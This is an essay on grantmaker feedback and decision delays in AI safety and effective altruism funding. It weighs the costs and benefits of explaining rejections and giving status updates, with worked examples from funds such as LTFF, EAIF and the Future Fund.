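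Accurate feedback can also discourage people from trying again. *Reacting to failure* describes someone close to its author who attempted something ambitious, made mistakes and then received feedback that was too harsh. The author doesn't dispute that the feedback was true, but thinks it makes another attempt less likely at a time when effective altruism lacks people who can start large projects. This is a second-hand account of feedback on a failed project, so it is weak evidence of how applicants react to a one-line reason for a refusal.

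### Angry applicants

Some applicants argue with the feedback they receive. When a reader of Linch's essay proposed a dropdown menu of rejection reasons, Buck Shlegeris, the EAIF grantmaker quoted in the essay, replied that the problem with such statements was the risk that the applicant would get "really mad at you", rather than the time they took to write. A grantmaker can reduce this risk by wording the feedback carefully and showing it to colleagues, but that takes time. Shlegeris also thought that someone who felt insulted might complain about the grantmaker to everyone they met for the next five years, which could interfere with the grantmaker's other plans.

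Polite replies take time as well. In the comments on the same essay, someone who held no position at any funder called a founder's pitch "really bad" and questioned the founder's motives. The founder, whose organisation had received several unexplained rejections, thanked the commenter, explained that the pitch was a quick forum post and not the grant application, offered to send a fuller presentation, and asked for a call. About a week later the founder pointed to a new paper on the idea. All of this was reasonable, but a grantmaker with hundreds of declined applicants could not keep up with many such exchanges. Low finds it hard to tell whether people who write back want a clarification, an appeal or an argument.

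The Future Fund faced the problem on a larger scale, with about 1,700 applications to its 2022 open call. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, said afterwards that it was impossible to give constructive feedback on thousands of applications. Beckstead, who answered for the fund, said it could probably do so if it had to, but that detailed feedback for everyone would significantly reduce what it achieved that year. The fund preferred to spend the time on deciding promptly, running its other grant programmes and hiring.

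Ferenc Huszár, a reader, argued that if a small team could assess thousands of proposals in two weeks well enough to give away hundreds of millions of dollars, it surely understood them well enough to say something useful about each. On advice, the funders can fairly reply that someone can see that a proposal is not among the best 5% without knowing how to improve it. But Huszár was asking for much less. Even learning whether anyone had spent more than a minute on their application would have told applicants something, and the fund could report that without knowing how to improve the project.

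Huszár also suggested hiring someone to follow the decisions and turn them into feedback. Beckstead gave several reasons against this. Early hires shape an organisation's culture, so the fund wanted to choose them slowly, and it had other jobs to fill. The feedback would have to meet a certain standard, so experienced staff would need to supervise it. An angry applicant might also use a badly worded sentence to embarrass the fund on Twitter or threaten to sue. Most applicants were strangers to the fund and did not belong to the effective altruism community.

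Beckstead stressed that a small risk for each applicant adds up. If one message in a thousand led to a public row, and the fund sent 1,600, the chance of at least one row would be about 80%. Robert Wiblin, another participant in the discussion, expected roughly one recipient in a hundred to get angry and cause trouble, which would mean about 16 incidents from a single call. Neither gave data for these fears, and most incidents would presumably be unpleasant emails, not lawsuits.

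TripleByte, which interviewed programmers on behalf of employers, gave every candidate feedback, however badly the interview had gone. John Maxwell, a former insider, wrote that fears of lawsuits and public relations disasters had turned out to be much overblown, even at a massive scale. His account is better evidence than a guess, but it is only one person's and concerns a different kind of assessment. TripleByte commented on narrow skills, such as using a debugger, and candidates may accept such comments more easily than doubts about their judgement or the value of their life's work. Its interviewers were also less likely than AI safety grantmakers to keep meeting the people they had turned down.

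Beckstead did not rule out giving more feedback in future, perhaps through a partly standardised process for applicants who wanted it and had very nearly received a grant. The fund planned to reconsider before its next open call, but FTX collapsed that November.

### Weighing the benefit against the costs

These arguments fit together in a simple condition, offered here as an illustration and not as a rule that any of these grantmakers uses. Feedback to a declined applicant is worth giving when

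**p × V > t × w + r × H**

- *p* is the chance that the feedback helps, and *V* is the value it adds if it does.
- *t* is the number of hours it takes, including checking and replies, and *w* is the value of a grantmaker's hour.
- *r* is the chance that it does harm that silence would not have done, and *H* is the cost of that harm.

Suppose that a fund turns down the researcher who wanted $35,000, and that feedback, if it works, raises the project from just below the funding bar to 1.5 times the bar. The fund then gains half the value of the grant, so *V* is $17,500. A grantmaker who directs $20 million a year in 2,000 working hours directs $10,000 an hour. If an extra hour of work makes that $10,000 do 5% more good, the hour is worth $500. Assume also that one person in a hundred will cause trouble, which is Wiblin's guess, and that each incident costs $10,000.

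The grantmaker can spend three hours writing detailed feedback and taking a follow-up call, or six minutes adding one sentence to the rejection. The remaining numbers are invented.

| | Detailed feedback | One sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it helps | 5% | 2% |
| Expected benefit (p × V) | $875 | $350 |
| Cost of time (t × w) | $1,500 | $50 |
| Expected harm (r × H) | $100 | $100 |
| Benefit minus costs | −$725 | +$200 |

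Detailed feedback isn't worth the time it takes, even if it never upsets anyone. To break even, it would have to help about 9% of the people who received it. Feedback on a near miss with one clear problem might well exceed that rate, and at a 20% chance of helping, the benefit rises to $3,500. Low told the same critical reader that feedback is most useful when an applicant came close and the decision-maker can describe a change that would probably lead to approval.

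The result also depends on how often feedback produces an outstanding project. If the researcher's project could become ten times as good as the bar, *V* would be $315,000, and three hours of feedback would be worth the time if it worked about once in 200 attempts. Linch's reason for spending time elsewhere is that top grants are so valuable, but their value also raises the possible reward from feedback. The argument holds only if feedback very rarely improves a project that much. Experienced grantmakers may be right that this is very rare, but funders that seldom give detailed feedback have had few chances to find out.

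For a single sentence, time matters much less. At these values, the sentence would be worthwhile unless an angry applicant cost the fund more than $30,000, the equivalent of 60 hours of a grantmaker's time. Shlegeris's point about careful wording is a stronger objection. If writing the sentence and having colleagues check it takes an hour altogether, the cost rises to $600, while the benefit is still $350. To be worthwhile, the sentence has to take less than half an hour. The case against short feedback therefore depends heavily on whether a funder can word it safely without starting afresh for every applicant.

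The difference adds up across a whole fund. LTFF left 615 applications unfunded in the year to March 2023, going by the figures in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*. Spending three hours on each would have taken 1,845 hours. Five managers working six hours a week would have needed more than a year, even if they read no new applications. Spending six minutes on each would have taken about 62 hours, or two weeks of the team's time. Some of those applicants had withdrawn or sent in something irrelevant, so the actual totals would have been lower.

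Wiblin defended the Future Fund with a similar comparison, arguing that proper feedback might take so much time that applicants' chances of getting money fell by 30% or 50%. Wiblin would rather have a 20% chance of a grant without feedback than a 10% chance with it, and most applicants would probably agree. But feedback could halve their chances only if it took about half of the time that would otherwise go into making grants, and writing one sentence per rejection would take far less. A commenter called Khorton, who regularly gave feedback to more than 80 people, objected that Wiblin was arguing against long letters and repeated correspondence, when several people had asked for a choice of standard reasons. Wiblin had seen people try written feedback and find it a nightmare, but replied that a form with the main reason picked from a list was "probably fine/good".

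## The case for telling applicants why

Applicants who object to unexplained refusals usually want only enough explanation to decide what to do next, and a sentence might be enough. Their case rests largely on accounts that declined applicants have published on the EA Forum and LessWrong, two discussion sites where grantmakers also post. These accounts are self-selected, since someone who shrugged off a refusal or got a helpful explanation has little reason to write about it. They can show how an unexplained refusal affects some people, but they can't be used to estimate how many are affected.

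### Applicants' accounts

The Romanian founder who wrote *Grantmakers should give more feedback* went to EAIF's office hours at a London conference in 2022 to ask about his own application. He got a polite but not very helpful reply, and found that many other people had the same complaint. He later heard from others who had been rejected several times for grants or career advice, many of whom felt frustrated and somewhat disrespected. He admits that the people he spoke to may not be typical.

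Vincent van der Holst, who was starting a business meant to raise money for effective altruism, described a similar experience in June 2022 in the comments on Linch's essay. Van der Holst had spent roughly 50 hours on proposals, and funders had rejected the project about four times without giving reasons. Van der Holst planned to apply again within months and expected another rejection. At a later conference, though, some of the grantmakers who had rejected the project commented on a short public version of the pitch. They were willing to give feedback in conversation, which takes longer than writing a sentence and leaves no written record.

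The volunteer community builder hamp called a generic rejection from EA Funds "extremely demotivating". A part-time EA Funds grantmaker who had not reviewed the application replied to hamp's post with sympathy and a link to notes on why grantmakers don't usually give feedback.

As far as their accounts show, none of these three applicants sought AI safety funding. Two had applied to EA Funds, which also ran LTFF.

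Arkose was a small nonprofit that held one-on-one calls with experienced machine learning professionals, such as professors and research engineers, to help them move into AI safety. It spoke to 311 of them between December 2023 and June 2025. About half answered a survey straight after the call, and 78% of those said the call had accelerated their involvement in the field. Over its last year, Arkose applied to all the major funders interested in this kind of work and to several minor ones. With little money left and little or no feedback, it chose to close rather than change its work drastically in the hope of pleasing funders. When a reader asked why funders had not been persuaded, Arkose suggested that they might have worried about putting senior researchers off AI safety, but stressed that this was only a guess.

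Arkose did receive some feedback, however. In an earlier appeal for donations, it wrote that several funders had told the organization it was close to their bar. Many declined applicants would be glad to know that much, but Arkose apparently still did not know why it had fallen short.

### Revise, reapply or stop

A declined applicant has to choose between improving the proposal, sending it elsewhere, waiting, and giving up. A commenter under *Grantmakers should give more feedback* compared this to exploring a very dark space. Applicants don't know whether they are close to success, so they can't judge how much effort to put into a fallback plan, whether to make small or large changes, or which direction to take.

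Arkose's case shows how much depends on the reason for a rejection. It wanted $200,000 to run for another year and expected to hold 300 to 800 calls, or about $250 to $670 of new money per call. The third doubt below is Arkose's own guess, and the others are hypothetical.

| What funders might have doubted | What Arkose might have done about it |
|---|---|
| Whether the survey meant much, when about half the participants had not answered | Contact a sample of those who had not answered |
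| Whether a call was worth its cost | Ask for less money, or call fewer and more promising people |
| Whether it was safe to approach senior researchers this way | Test the calls under an experienced researcher's supervision |
| Whether such calls could ever compete with the funders' other options | Close sooner |

Each doubt calls for a different response, and an organisation about to run out of money can't try them all. The funders may also have had no particular doubt and liked other projects slightly more. In that case they could have told Arkose that no redesign was likely to help.

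Funders sometimes decline or delay funding for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the work. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post from Coefficient Giving in May 2026, drew a question about why several well-regarded organisations still needed money. Its author gave several possible explanations. An organisation might want other sources of money so as not to depend on one funder, or its uses for more money might be good but fall below the funding bar. Coefficient Giving might have funded it recently and be unable to look at it again so soon, or its request might be waiting in a queue. A commenter noted that other funders would find it useful to know which explanation applied to which organisation. The organisations would also benefit from knowing, because one in the queue should wait, while one whose extra spending falls below the bar should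 probably change its plans.

Even rough feedback can be enough for an applicant to decide whether to continue a project. Another commenter under the Romanian founder's essay recalled that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) had rejected their application and said it would get no detailed feedback because it fell outside some top percentage of rejected applications. The commenter gave up on the project in that form and still thinks that was right. This is one person's recollection, and SFF's current rule against feedback "of any kind" would seem to rule out such a message.

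The same commenter fairly criticized the essay for listing ways in which more feedback would be nicer without putting numbers on the benefits, let alone the downsides. Van der Holst came closer to addressing the downsides by suggesting that a minute of feedback could save the funder more time than it took, since an applicant who knew the reason might not reapply, or might reapply with something better.

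Whether this works depends on how often feedback prevents a hopeless application. Suppose a sentence of feedback takes a grantmaker six minutes to write and another application takes 30 minutes to read. If only the grantmaker's time counts, the sentence has to stop one recipient in five from applying again, which seems hard to achieve. But van der Holst's 50 hours come to about 12 hours per application. If the grantmaker's time is worth $500 an hour, as in the earlier example, and the applicant's is worth $50, each hopeless application avoided saves $850, and the sentence is worth writing if it prevents one for every 17 people who receive it. The case for feedback is much stronger when applicants' time counts, and grantmakers mostly leave that time out of their arguments. Some recipients will apply again because they were given a reason, which is a gain only if the new proposal is much better.

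### "When in doubt, apply"

People in effective altruism often encourage one another to apply for things even when they doubt they will succeed. Funders have encouraged this too, as Open Philanthropy did in its 2025 call for technical research. The advice suits funders because a weak application takes them only a few minutes to review, and an unexpectedly good one may be very valuable. The Romanian founder argues that the advice becomes harmful when funders also withhold feedback and publish little about the chances of success. A steady stream of people then put effort into applications because others urged them to, and learn nothing from it.

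One commenter on the essay, who had also evaluated applications, agreed about the harm but wanted to change the advice rather than the feedback. Many people who have never dealt with the grant system think money is much easier to get than it is. This makes rejection more demoralising and makes it harder to raise money elsewhere, because everyone asks why you don't just apply for a grant. People then depend even more on a few overloaded funders. If fewer people applied, grantmakers might have time to give feedback.

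Another commenter doubted that people apply too often, at least for grants. They argued that applying is rarely a poor use of time unless the applicant hardly cares whether they get the grant or take their next-best option.

"When in doubt, apply" is right for an average applicant but may be quite wrong for a particular one. Suppose a grant is worth $5,000 more to someone than their next-best option, and applying takes 12 hours. At LTFF's 2023 success rate of 22%, the application is worth $1,100 on average, or about $90 an hour. If the person's real chance is 2%, it is worth about $8 an hour. After three unexplained rejections, the applicant has good reason to think the published rate doesn't apply to them, but they can't tell whether they have been unlucky or are wasting their time, and the advice is the same in either case.

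Encouraging people to apply may also stop working. A commenter on Coefficient Giving's recruitment post, who had sometimes been a temporary grantmaker for SFF, no longer urged suitable friends to answer such posts. The commenter's reason was a pattern in which an organisation says it desperately needs people, thousands of very smart ones put great effort into applying, and it wants none of them. Another reader had messaged a couple of people to ask whether to apply, hoping for a quick "nah" if it wasn't worthwhile, and had heard nothing. These complaints are about jobs rather than grants, and the post's author replied that some of the roles often suited people straight out of university. But Coefficient Giving had just extended its deadline because too few people had applied.

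### Respect, and who leaves

Linch had argued that the people a grant might help matter more than applicants' feelings. The Romanian founder doesn't dispute this, and says that disappointed applicants do not count for more than children with malaria. But he objects that a rule can look right in each individual case and still do harm when a whole movement follows it. He compares withholding feedback to a thought experiment about a burning building, in which you can rescue either a child or a Picasso that you could sell to save many more children. He would save the child, and thinks that a movement whose members calmly choose the painting will repel most people and damage its reputation. The analogy is a stretch, since nobody's life depends on a rejection email. His more modest underlying claim, which could be tested, is that people who give their time to a cause will drift away without some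 sign that others value their effort.

Declined applicants differ in how strongly they feel this. Van der Holst understood the funders' reasons for saying nothing and did not feel insulted, but found a plain no harder to accept than a no with a reason. Another reader of Linch's essay would rather have slightly hurt feelings than not know why they were declined. One person who replied to hamp was angrier, and took the generic email to mean that the funder valued its own time much more than the applicant's. This person wished that people in the community would say so openly, so that both sides could discuss whether it was true.

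A standard phrase chosen from a list might not make applicants feel respected. A fund manager who hoped to introduce some low-effort, general feedback told readers of the Romanian founder's essay that it might be mildly useful to applicants but probably would not make the funder seem warmer. People feel respected when someone is visibly willing to spend time on their concerns, and any sign of automation undermines that feeling. If this is right, the arguments from learning and from respect support different remedies. A ticked box can help an applicant decide whether to reapply, but it may further offend one who already feels slighted.

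The claim that silence drives people out of AI safety has become more prominent as more people try to enter the field. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026), whose author has received several rejections, argues that generic rejections discourage people who could have contributed, and that some then leave the field. It points out that the same letter may go to people who narrowly missed a place, people who need more training and people who applied to the wrong programme. Someone who has already taken the recommended introductory course can feel stuck when another rejection recommends it again. The essay is about training fellowships, not grants, and does not count how many people leave.

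A rejection can end someone's career in the field whether or not it comes with a reason. *I'm leaving AI alignment* describes one man's four years of trying to become a researcher on how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. After nine months of funding, spread over 2019, he applied to LTFF and another fund. Both turned him down, and he knew of no other promising source of money. He left, but wrote that people had treated him well and that only he should have acted differently. He needed money more than an explanation, and so did Arkose, although an explanation might have helped Arkose get money.

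Measuring how explanations affect retention would require comparing rejected applicants who got reasons with similar ones who didn't. An audit of 17 AI safety talent programmes, posted on the same forum as *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, found that none had published any follow-up of the people it rejected. Not every departure is a loss, since a researcher who learns that several funders doubt their research ability may move to work that suits them better, and an honest reason might make this happen sooner.

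### What only the reviewer knows

In the comments on Linch's essay, David Reinstein argued for feedback on grounds other than applicants' feelings. Nobody is sure which approaches to reducing long-term risks will work, and a large part of many projects is working out what people should do and why. A grantmaker has read at least some of a proposal and taken it seriously, as few other people will. Reinstein values academic reviewers' comments for the same reason, since academics are busy with their own papers and seldom read one another's carefully. If the grantmaker gives no feedback, the field loses one of the few close readings the idea will get.

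Reinstein thought a comment could be useful without dramatically changing anyone's plans. The applicant could weigh it with everything else they knew and send a short reply, from which the grantmaker might also learn something. Ideally, the exchange would be public. Reinstein accepted that this applied much less to rejections based on doubts about the applicant, which Linch had described as the usual kind. So the argument is strongest for research proposals rejected because of the idea itself.

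The obvious objection is that the people with this knowledge have the least time to share it. In a recruitment post, Coefficient Giving said it expected a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and warned that without one more hire, such sums usually sat unspent for another year. One of the Romanian founder's readers believed that rejections contributed greatly to burnout, but still opposed asking grantmakers for more feedback because it would worsen the shortage of evaluators.

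One commenter, who had received both rejections and grants, asked why one particular grantmaker's opinion should matter so much and suggested that applicants instead consult career advisers, the leaders of a local group and anyone working at a relevant organisation. Others pointed out that most people know nobody who understands how grantmakers think, and that local leaders usually don't understand it either. The essay's author had himself founded a national group. The first commenter conceded the point and decided that they had been unusually lucky.

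Another participant thought that grantmakers' reasons for not giving feedback applied even more strongly to outside advisers. An outsider has to read the application on top of a full-time job. Telling a friend that an idea makes no sense is harder than telling a stranger, especially when the friend will then ask how to fix it. And applicants may take the advice just as seriously, even though the adviser knows less about what funders currently want.

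An outsider can spot an obviously bad idea, but only the evaluators know what counted against the application they read. The stranger who called van der Holst's pitch "really bad" complained that it showed no relevant experience and no sign of an adviser, though van der Holst says the full presentation covered both. The criticism may still have been useful, but it concerned a different document from the one funders had rejected.

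Some applicants can ask evaluators for feedback directly. One commenter on Linch's essay recalled that someone they had rejected in 2019 wrote before a conference to ask for feedback, and the commenter was happy to meet and give it. Larks, the grantmaker who had kept structured scores private, disliked the idea of meeting angry or ingratiating applicants at conferences. This route works best for people who can attend conferences and are confident enough to ask.

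### Does the funder have good reasons?

James, the former government grantmaker who challenged Low, suspected that funders often used lack of time as an excuse. James had sometimes been unable to give feedback, and had come to think that such silence often concealed poor reasoning. A fund ought to record what its evaluators believed about a proposal and what changed their minds, because otherwise it can't find its mistakes or notice a bias that affects many decisions. James asked how grantmakers could be confident in their decisions without such a record.

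Low objects that such records need a lot of work before a fund can share them. That is a reason to keep existing records private, but not a reason to have none, and James's last reply focused on funds that have none. Without a clear record, a fund can't check later whether its reason for making a grant predicted success. Low and James could both be right, but about different funds. ARM Fund's process produces a written assessment of every application, so an applicant who hears nothing from a fund like that shouldn't conclude that it had no reasons. But a written reason can be bad, and applicants who never see it can't point out a factual mistake.

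*Reflections on applications rejections and feedback*, by someone who has evaluated applications for AI Safety Camp, helps explain when evaluators are likely to have a reason they could give. In the author's experience, evaluators know why an applicant failed and could write it down when applicants have to meet a fixed standard. They spend most of their time on borderline cases, and if the author can't say why someone failed, the evaluation isn't finished. When many people compete for a few places, evaluators instead skim for the best candidates, and most of the others fail because they didn't stand out. Sometimes an application gives an evaluator a bad feeling that is hard to put into words and may be mistaken. Checking it would take work, and other candidates are just as good.

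Grant decisions fall somewhere between applying a fixed standard and running a competition. A fund that compares an average score with a threshold is applying something like a fixed standard, so by this reasoning it should usually be able to explain a near miss. SFF's rankings are closer to a competition, but even there, "many others were stronger, and we did not look at yours in detail" is a true and useful answer, though unflattering to the funder.

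The Romanian founder wanted stronger accountability. In the humanist organisations he knew, members could vote out their leaders, and he proposed that effective altruists vote on policies such as this one. A vote would show how many people want more feedback but not whether feedback improves projects, and the voters would be deciding how to use time that donors pay for.

When funders don't explain a rejection, other people guess at the reasons. After AI Safety Camp had trouble finding money in 2024, a commenter on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* put the chance that funders had some good reason at more than 30%, and asked whether anyone had written the case against the camp. Critics in the discussion brought up the camp's shortage of established mentors, its small number of papers and one organiser's ability to tell good research from bad. The organisers answered these points at length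 without knowing which of them, if any, had mattered to a funder. A former participant who had given €5,000, and who might never have become an AI safety researcher without the camp, was unimpressed by the competence of AI safety funders and did not consider a rejection from them strong evidence that a project was a bad idea.

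## The view that silence and delay do more harm than missing reasons

Some applicants would accept a rejection without reasons if funders told them when to expect a decision and wrote again whenever the date slipped. They think months of silence do more harm than an unexplained rejection, because a rejected applicant can look for money elsewhere. Most of the grantmakers' objections to individual feedback don't apply to status updates, which give applicants little to argue with.

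### AI Safety Support

AI Safety Support was an Australia-based group that helped people who wanted to work on AI safety but didn't know anyone in the field. It ran a newsletter, a Slack workspace and a popular page of links, offered free health coaching, and fiscally sponsored other people's projects. The forum entry *AI Safety Support (Organisation)* reports that by July 2022 the group had received $200,000 from SFF, $200,000 from the Future Fund and $25,000 from EA Funds. The Future Fund collapsed that November.

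In July 2023 the group's founder, JJ Hepburn, announced an indefinite pause. He wrote that a lack of money was only part of the reason and that he wasn't looking for offers. When readers asked for more detail, he said he was burnt out and the group had run out of money while waiting for LTFF to decide on its application. By then, even if LTFF had funded the group in full, he would not have stayed in charge after that money was spent. One commenter thought the group closed entirely because of money, since people who don't get paid tend to quit.

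A few days after the announcement, Hepburn found out that LTFF was itself short of money, which was why it had not decided on his application. Bergal, Zhang, Habryka and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*, explained that the fund had put roughly the bottom 40% of the grants above its current bar on hold. It had been spending about $1 million a month, and on 3 July it had $992,870 left. Hepburn concluded that LTFF would already have rejected his application if it had fallen below the normal bar, so the silence had been fairly good news.

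The delay had also lost Hepburn a donor. A few weeks earlier, he had talked to someone who could have funded the group's next year. This person hesitated mainly because LTFF had not decided, and assumed that LTFF had plenty of money and so must have some concern about the group. Hepburn thinks that if he had known LTFF's real position, he could have passed it on and helped with both his own shortage and the fund's.

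His account of that conversation is the only one published, and the donor might have found another reason to say no. An honest update would also have been a little less flattering than Hepburn implies, because the grants on hold were the weakest of those LTFF wanted to make. But a message saying "we would like to fund this and can't afford it yet" would still have been much better than what the donor imagined.

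Such a message would have taken very little time to send. LTFF was receiving about 90 applications a month in early 2023 and had funded about 30% of applications over the previous year, so perhaps 27 a month met the standard for funding and 11 went on hold. Writing to 11 people at six minutes each would have taken about an hour a month, and the fund could have sent them all the same email.

At least some applicants seem to have heard nothing. Under the *April 2023 grant recommendations*, a reader asked whether the LTFF had told people their applications were on hold, because an applicant they had just talked to didn't know. Another applicant replied that they had applied at the end of April and emailed twice over the next four months without an answer. The fund apologised for missing the emails and said that an explanation should have just arrived.

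### Certainty before speed

Hepburn has since argued that punctuality matters more than speed. He would rather expect a decision in 90 days and get it in 85 than expect it in 30 and get it in 35. An applicant whose decision is overdue doesn't know whether to take another job, follow up with the fund or keep waiting. Hepburn lost sleep over this, and worried about how soon he could send another email without seeming pushy to the person who would decide whether he kept his job.

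He thinks published averages can even make the uncertainty worse. If the median response takes 30 days and an applicant has waited 35, the answer isn't technically late and could come tomorrow or in another month. He compares this to a taxi app that shows the worldwide average wait over the past year when the customer wants to see where the driver is.

Hepburn therefore wants grantmakers to set a hard due date and to reduce lateness before they try to reduce the total time. If he ever applied for a grant again, he would set his own date and withdraw the next day if he had heard nothing. That would give him certainty, but a fund that rejects weak applications quickly is left with the better ones, so an applicant who withdraws after two months may be giving up an above-average chance. By his own reasoning, his group's application was one of the better ones.

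Hepburn has a similar concern about renewals. He knows someone who spent a year on a grant-funded project, applied for a second year of funding and was turned down. He thinks this feels more like being fired by a manager one has never met than like having an application rejected.

After the closure, several people told Hepburn about their own bad experiences. Some had received money more than once but had decided never to apply again, and some had left their work or the field. A fund would count these people as successes in its figures. They are a self-selected group, and Hepburn admits that he heard many more unhappy stories after making his own public.

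In another of his examples, a fund rejected a project, apparently because a weak version might crowd out a better one. Someone who was planning a better version heard about the rejection, concluded that funders weren't interested in the idea, and gave up without applying. A status update would not have helped, because this person needed to know why the fund had rejected the first project.

### A complaint and a reply

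In March 2024 a psychotherapist published a complaint about EAIF. He had applied for a small grant to give free therapy to people in effective altruism who couldn't afford it, and had since waited almost five months and sent 35 emails to three fund managers. Caleb Parikh, who led EA Funds and was acting chair of EAIF, replied under the complaint, as did the manager responsible for the application.

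| Date | The applicant's account | The fund's account |
|---|---|---|
| October and November 2023 | He applied on 20 October with a hard deadline of 24 November. An automatic reply led him to expect a decision by then, so he paused taking new clients. The deadline passed in silence. | The manager made an initial decision only on 20 November and a final recommendation on 30 November, and apologised for both delays. |
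| December 2023 | Parikh promised an update within days on 5 December, and a decision within a week on 18 December. Neither arrived. | Parikh generally described these dates as aims and not commitments, but accepted blame for not making that clear. |
| 30 January 2024 | Parikh wrote that the fund was interested in a grant on different terms, subject to legal review. He took this as a yes and stopped accepting new clients completely. | EAIF had rejected the original proposal, because it could not show a clear public benefit, and was exploring another version. Parikh did not know that he had stopped taking clients. |
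| February and March 2024 | On 23 February Parikh promised an update within two weeks. He had received none by 8 March. | Parikh had written on 4 March that the grant was legally difficult and that the fund was still exploring it. |

The two accounts mostly agree about what happened but disagree about what the messages meant. One commenter read the quoted sentence from 5 December as a commitment and the one from 18 December as only a prediction. Another pointed out that someone told to expect a decision this week will naturally assume one is almost certain within three weeks. If that isn't so, the fund should add that the decision could easily take a month or more.

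Several readers thought the applicant had also made mistakes. They argued that an expression of interest isn't a commitment, and that he could have asked for a start date some months after approval, as academics often do. Others replied that a therapist can't suddenly drop patients when a grant arrives, and that a fund with many first-time applicants should expect some of them to misread it.

This case counts against the view that any news is better than none. The applicant received four messages about timing or progress and reorganised his work around them. The messages may have done more harm than silence, because the dates were too optimistic and the encouraging news came before the lawyers had finished. Parikh later wrote that it would have been better to reject the application outright, even if that had lowered his chance of getting the money. A useful update would have to give the likely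 outcome as well as a date, and tell the applicant not to change any plans yet.

Other applicants described similar waits in the same discussion. One had waited four months for LTFF without a reply to their emails, and couldn't understand why the fund didn't publish its actual response times. Another received a grant after a few months, and thought this wasn't especially slow but was much slower than the application form had suggested. A third complained that when feedback finally came, it contained factual errors, such as the claim that the organisation's accounts weren't public. Parikh denied making factual errors, and they did not resolve the disagreement.

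### The figures, and who answered the survey

Parikh answered the complaint with figures for all of EA Funds.

| Applications received in the last | Mean time | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 14 days | 15 days |
| 60 days | 23 days | 20 days |
| 90 days | 25 days | 20 days |

Parikh also reported average scores from an anonymous feedback form. Applicants rated the process 4.67 out of 5 overall, the processing time 4.58, the evaluation time 4.3 and communication with evaluators 4.7.

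The mix of people who filled in the form may explain why these scores conflict with the complaints. A reader asked what proportion of applicants had answered, but Parikh did not have the number available. Another asked how satisfaction had changed over time and whether waits differed between successful and declined applicants, but Parikh's replies did not cover either point. EA Funds invited at least some declined applicants to rate the process, since hamp's rejection email contained such a request. But if the form normally goes out with the decision, people who are still waiting can't use it to complain about the wait.

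The survey is decent evidence that many applicants were content, but it can't show that bad experiences were rare, partly because the response rate is missing. If three applicants in ten answered and gave 4.67 on average, and the other seven would have given 3.5, the true average would be about 3.85. Even among those who answered, the average could be 4.67 if one person in twelve gave the lowest possible score and everyone else gave the highest. Parikh accepted that the figures might be incomplete and thought that missed emails and miscommunication accounted for most of the negative experiences.

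The turnaround figures have a different weakness. They cover only people who applied in the last 90 days, so they leave out the longer waits that people were complaining about. The applicant with the four-month wait suggested looking only at applications at least three months old, giving several percentiles, and stating how many people still had no answer. Parikh thought this was reasonable.

The size of LTFF's queue gives a rough check on the 25 days in the table. In a steady queue, the average number of open applications equals the number arriving per day multiplied by the average wait in days. Parikh mentioned that LTFF had more than 100 applications in its pipeline. LTFF received about 911 applications in 2023, or 2.5 a day, which implies an average wait of at least 40 days, well above 25. LTFF may have been slower than its sister funds, and some of the 100 may have been approved grants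 waiting for paperwork, so the two numbers don't contradict each other. But an LTFF applicant who expected to wait 25 days could easily have been disappointed.

### How a good median hides a bad tail

Suppose a fund receives 100 applications. It decides 55 of them in 20 days, 25 in 40 days, 10 in 70 days and the last 10, which have legal complications, in 180 days. The median is 20 days and the mean is 46. The fund can truthfully advertise that it usually replies within three weeks, but almost half of its applicants will wait longer.

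Now suppose the fund changes nothing except the deadline it announces.

| Announced deadline | Applicants who hear in time | Late decisions | Total days overdue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 55% | 45 | 2,600 |
| 40 days | 80% | 20 | 1,700 |
| 70 days | 90% | 10 | 1,100 |

A 70-day deadline removes more than half of the overdue time, although nobody gets an answer any sooner. For the rest, the fund can write to the last ten applicants before day 70 to explain that the lawyers need longer and give a new date. At LTFF's 2023 volume, one application in ten would have meant about 91 messages a year, or fewer than two a week. A deadline set at the median would have meant writing to hundreds of people.

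An applicant in this example should expect to wait 46 days on average when they apply. One who has heard nothing by day 40 must be among the slowest fifth and should expect to wait another 85 days on average. The applicant can't work this out from a median, and is likely to think the answer must be close.

A long deadline may put off somebody who needs an answer in six weeks and would probably have got one. The fund can avoid this by publishing both its usual response time and the time by which 90% of applicants have heard. A commenter on the complaint against EAIF proposed something similar and added that funders should tell applicants when to send a reminder. Publishing both times would answer much of Hepburn's objection to averages, since applicants would know when a wait had become unusual.

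### Why decisions run late

Part-time staff are the most obvious cause. In a discussion under Zhang (2023), *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, Habryka estimated that LTFF made about 250 grants a year with the equivalent of roughly one and a half full-time people. EAIF had even less staff time. It had five part-time managers in the summer of 2023, but only one and an acting chair by the end of the year. The remaining manager doubted that the fund had had the equivalent of more than a quarter of one full-time person over the previous three months.

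Rolling applications made LTFF's workload harder to manage. When LTFF worked in rounds, its managers could set aside a few busy weeks for reviewing applications. Once people could apply at any time, each application had its own deadline, and managers had to keep regular hours alongside their main jobs. Every application passed through the chair, who also tracked the deadlines, so all of them could be delayed when the chair was busy. Applications to LTFF rose from an average of 35 a month in late 2021 to 69 in 2022 and 90 in early 2023.

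LTFF already had automatic deadline notifications in 2023, but these alone did not solve the problem. A fund manager thought that people who have ignored one deadline find it much easier to ignore the next. The fund planned to clear its backlog and then make particular people responsible for their colleagues' deadlines.

A few applications take far longer than the rest, and Parikh attributed most of the long delays to unrelated problems, such as a complicated legal question or a fault in the tracking software. Some applicants also took weeks to answer short questions, or got money elsewhere without telling the fund. The legally complex grants that caused friction with CEA also took a disproportionate amount of time, according to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. A fund can usually recognise a legally complex proposal early, so it could warn the applicant then.

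Lack of money also causes delay. A fund that can't afford a good project may hold on to the application in the hope of donations, or try to interest another funder. LTFF did both in 2023, and Zhang said that each took time. Because of the shortage, Zhang also put fundraising and public communication ahead of answering applicants. This is understandable in a fund with one month's money left, but Hepburn's donor shows that fundraising and answering applicants can overlap, since an applicant who knows that a fund is short of money may bring it some.

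Some delays may be deliberate. One critic of the therapist, who worked with paying clients, wrote that taking longer than planned is sometimes a polite way to turn someone down. Nobody at an AI safety fund has admitted to this. But if applicants suspect it, one may interpret a fund's silence as a rejection while another assumes the fund will approve the grant once it has the money.

### Is two months slow?

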